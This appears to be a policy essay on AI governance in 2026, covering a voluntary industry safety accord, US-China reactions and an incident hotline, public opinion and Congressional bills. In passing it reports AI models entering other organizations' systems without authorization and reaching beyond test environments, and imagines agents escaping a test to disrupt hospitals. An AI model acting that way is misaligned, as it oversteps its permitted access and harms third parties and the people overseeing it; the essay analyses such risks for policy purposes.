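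1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. It also ensures that they don't hack or enter other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

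The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026). He suggested that a committee of about ten people would monitor it, and said he would soon name someone to oversee it. The signatories acknowledged that it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

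None of the four layers limits how fast a company may improve its models, which was Amodei's main request. Rugaber and colleagues point out that companies were already taking some of the measures or had promised to. Amodei signed, but told reporters that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

The accord could still have helped if it made the companies more confident in one another. Six competitors publicly signed the same promises, so each knows what the others have promised. But each company chooses its own auditor, and the auditor reports to that company's board. As Mascellino describes the four layers, none gives the reports to rivals or to a regulator.

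In the earlier example of a costly signal, a company that was hiding violations lost 5 units by admitting evaluators, more than the 3 it gained from its rivals' trust. If it can pick an auditor who has only a 40% chance of finding the violations, its expected loss falls to 2. That is less than the 3 it gains, so it signs as readily as an honest company does, and its rivals learn nothing from the signature.

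Amodei (2026) later wrote that the accord advocated steps similar to his own embedded evaluators. However, an auditor who checks a company's controls may see much less than a team with ongoing, employee-like access. The accord lets companies decide how much access to give.

Outside experts disagreed about whether to rely on the companies. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought the accord balanced regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety. His colleague Robin Jia was skeptical of relying so heavily on self-policing. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, said that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the "race dynamics" among developers would reduce the risks. His objection is the closest to the insiders' own diagnosis, since a company that cuts corners because it expects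 its rivals to do so needs some assurance that they won't.

The insiders' warnings were probably one of several sources of pressure for an accord, which came 17 days after Amodei's essay. The clause about hacking followed incidents at three of the signatories. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organizations' systems without authorization, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed that models had reached beyond their test environments. The midterm elections were five weeks away, and voters in both parties opposed new data centers in their communities. Trump said the executives had agreed to ease that opposition by giving more money to local schools or by reducing energy costs.

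The incidents, the warnings and the election may together explain why the White House wanted an announcement that month, but less about its content, which fitted the administration's existing policy.

### What Beijing heard in Amodei's essay

Amodei appealed to China in his essay, writing that slowing AI worldwide would require its cooperation. He also called for the United States to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

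Chinese officials and state media replied mainly to the second part. On September 13 the Global Times, a state-run newspaper, called the essay "packed with containment provisions targeting China" and, in essence, a Cold War playbook for AI. The next day Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said that all parties should work together and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI. In ABC News' account, the ministry complained about the hostility that came with the idea of slower development but did not reject the idea itself.

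The essay also came out at a bad time, a few days after three US security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to copy the abilities of American models through distillation, or training one model on another's answers. China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation groundless, said that many AI companies use distillation, and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly.

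Chinese suspicion of American motives on AI predated Amodei's essay. In July, Asia Times reported that Chinese state media and commentators thought the Trump administration wanted to discuss AI at the coming summit because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand. They expected Washington to tighten its controls on Chinese AI whatever happened at the summit. If Chinese leaders shared that view, the essay confirmed what they already believed and probably had little further effect on their policy.

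Readers in Beijing may also have taken Amodei to be speaking for Washington, much as Chinese military researchers saw AlphaGo as an extension of American state power. If so, they would have read his plan as an American strategy of containment, but Trump dismissed it the day after Amodei published it.

No Chinese company or regulator is publicly known to have changed course because of the September warnings, though a company could have delayed a model without telling anyone. In an article that appeared around the same time, the head of China's Ministry of State Security called for a faster start on a system for "preventing and managing AI security risks". At the Washington summit later that month, President Xi Jinping said that AI must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), while Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity.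 The Chinese statements show that China's leaders take some AI risks seriously, but not that American insiders persuaded them to. China's 2017 plan had already called for safety assessment.

### Why chip controls divide the audience

Some American critics thought that the plan Beijing called containment would help China. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, argues that the plan threatens both ways to win the AI race. One is to reach superintelligence first, which a slowdown would delay. The other is to supply the open-weight model, which anybody can download and modify, that everyone else builds on. Amodei wants inspectors inside the laboratory, tests before release and an owner who can withdraw a dangerous model, but nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once others have copied it. Leavy says that China already leads in open-weight models, and that people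 downloaded one of them, Qwen, three billion times in six months.

Simple arithmetic shows how both sides could feel threatened. Suppose Chinese companies are six months behind American ones and both normally work at the same speed. The table shows the gap a year later if one or both work at half speed.

| Who works at half speed | Gap after a year, in months of full-speed work |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 6 |
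| Both countries | 6 |
| Only American companies | 0 |
| Only Chinese companies, because they lack chips | 12 |

Leavy fears the third case, in which China catches up, and Beijing fears the fourth. Even an equal slowdown favors the leader in one respect, because Chinese companies working at half speed would need a year to cover a gap of six months' full-speed work. People in Beijing therefore have a point when they say that calls to slow down would preserve the American lead, even if the person making the call is thinking only about safety.

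Export controls change the incentives of American companies in the other direction. An American executive who is considering slowing down worries that a Chinese company will keep going. If chip controls hold that company back, the American company loses less by waiting, so its belief threshold falls. The controls also reassure the executive about other American companies, because they can't as easily use China to justify racing.

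A package that brings American companies closer to an agreement can also move China further from one, because the same controls make mutual restraint less attractive to China. It would be agreeing to stay in second place while the United States kept the better chips. In the first assurance game, if the value China put on mutual restraint fell from 4 to 2.5, it would prefer to race alone, which is worth 3, however confident it was that the United States would hold back. China may also think the United States less likely to show restraint, because a country that is restricting its rival still appears to be competing.

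Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked, from Beijing's point of view: if the United States wants China's help with safety while restricting its access to computing power, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

Amodei answers that the lead makes caution possible, and that an authoritarian country that caught up would itself be dangerous. In his November essay, he again asked the United States to coordinate with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". Someone who shares his view of the Chinese government could reasonably accept a smaller chance of an agreement with China in exchange for a more secure lead.

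But if the lead is as short as the two to three months that Asia Society estimated, even a modest American slowdown would need China's agreement. The United States could offer to relax some controls in return for restraint that inspectors could verify. This would give China a reason to agree, but the United States would be giving up chips that are hard to take back if the deal collapsed. A less ambitious option is for the two governments to negotiate over dangers unrelated to who is ahead, as they did in September.

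### Where the AI hotline came from

After a three-day summit in Washington, the United States and China announced on September 25 and 26 that they would set up a communication channel for AI incidents. They also created a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) presents this as following "weeks of growing calls" for stricter regulation, which could suggest that the warnings led to the agreement. The dates don't support that:

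- May 13–15: Trump visited Beijing and, as WOKV reported, invited Xi to the White House for September 24. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* lists AI safety among the issues that loomed over the visit and mentions newly announced channels for consultation.
- July: Reuters' sources said that the two governments would hold AI talks in September, with Bessent leading the American side. Asia Times expected the risks of frontier AI and the protection of intellectual property to top the summit agenda.
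- September 19–20: Bessent worked on the channel with Chinese officials, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.
- September 21: Lawrence and Nitzberg (2026), in *Trump to decide whether to green light US-China artificial intelligence 'hotline' agreement*, reported that the agreement was waiting for Trump's decision.

The summit had been scheduled almost four months before Pachocki and Coxon spoke out, and the AI talks had been planned at least five weeks before they did. The May visit came before the Hugging Face break-in and the employees' letter. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), written in May, credited the leaders' meeting with helping the two countries approach AI issues more pragmatically.

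The September warnings could still have influenced Trump's final decision, which he made less than two weeks after Amodei's essay. He was facing questions about AI safety, which gave him a reason to approve an agreement that his officials had ready. His remark four days later that he "didn't want to do anything" suggests that he approved it without enthusiasm. The best evidence would be records of what his advisers told him that week, which aren't public. Warnings from earlier years may also have helped to put AI on the agenda, but confirming that would require the same records.

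Bessent led the talks even though he had said in public that China would never pause. This was consistent, because a hotline doesn't require either country to slow down. If a Chinese company's AI agents escaped from a test and disrupted American hospitals, American officials with no way to ask China what had happened might take the accident for an attack and retaliate. Both countries want to avoid that even if they intend to race as fast as they can, so a hotline makes sense in a prisoner's dilemma as well as in an assurance game. The hotline is therefore weak evidence that either government has become more willing to slow down.

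The US-China channel for reporting AI incidents could later make the shared danger more believable, because a government that reports its own accidents shows its rival that it too has trouble controlling AI. But Berkowitz notes that nobody has said which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. The governments didn't even settle on a name for the technology. The White House said that both had agreed to call it "super intelligence", while the Chinese announcement called it AI throughout.

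ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, thought the summit's emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management could make relations more stable than the leaders' personal diplomacy alone. If so, officials who talk regularly might more quickly correct mistakes like the one American analysts made about Soviet missiles.

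### What the public thought

Rugaber and colleagues reported that by late September 2026, Americans were worried enough about AI that the White House held the meeting on the accord partly to address their fears. Some of that worry predated the year's warnings, since Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues had found in 2024 that American voters favored slower AI development.

It is hard to tell how much the insiders added to public concern about AI. Measuring this would require polls asking the same question before and after they spoke, and even then other news would make any change hard to attribute. On September 8 alone, Coxon resigned, Bessent ruled out a pause, and OpenAI revealed that an unreleased model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Someone who told a pollster the following week that AI was moving too fast might have been thinking of the proof,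 a resignation thread or a nearby data center.

Most candidates also focused on concerns other than human survival. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, found that candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI didn't seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Politicians therefore would have had reasons to regulate AI even if every insider had stayed silent.

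### Three proposals in Congress

By December 4, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, and none had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* explains that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, whereas the White House framework would override state laws and create no regulator. The proposals differ mainly in how much they would require of every company:

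| Proposal | Who is behind it | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Representative Lori Trahan | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Has one Republican backer | Puts government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

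The insiders' main fear in 2026 was that companies would use each model to build a more powerful one before anyone could control it. A company could do this with unreleased models, so a rule about releases, such as the one in the MONITOR Act, would do little to prevent it. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what insiders asked for, because its evaluators could see companies' internal research and the government could limit how fast that research moves.

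It also resembles the outline for legislation that Amodei published on November 30, which includes embedded evaluators and speed limits. The resemblance is weak evidence of influence, because other people had proposed both ideas, and companies and congressional staff may have discussed them privately before either text appeared. It would be better evidence if a sponsor had quoted an insider when introducing a bill, or if a drafter had said where a clause came from. The insiders who testified in person that October, including Coxon, Kokotajlo and Turner, spoke to the New York City Council, which has no power over national AI policy.

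Some legislators don't take the companies' warnings at face value. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, wrote in September that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists "to do the very opposite". He cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. A legislator who hears OpenAI's chief scientist ask for enforceable safety standards, then meets a lobbyist opposing one, has good reason to judge the company by its lobbying. The scientist may still be sincere, since employees don't control their employer's lobbying, but the lobbying weakens the effect of what they say.

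The elections improved the chances of a strong law. Democrats won both houses and will take control in January 2027, and WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda. A bill would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house to override his veto. Bessent's argument will be the obvious objection to any speed limit, because an American law would not slow down a Chinese company.

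Timing is another difficulty, because most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law. If Trump signed it in January 2027, they would take effect in July 2028. Amodei's September warning about a swarm of AI agents covered only the next 6 to 12 months. Christiano's three-year forecast runs to November 2029, and the 18-month delay would take up half of that period. Companies that expected a limit in July 2028 would also have a reason to do as much as possible before then, unless the law counted earlier progress against them or they agreed among themselves to observe the limit sooner.
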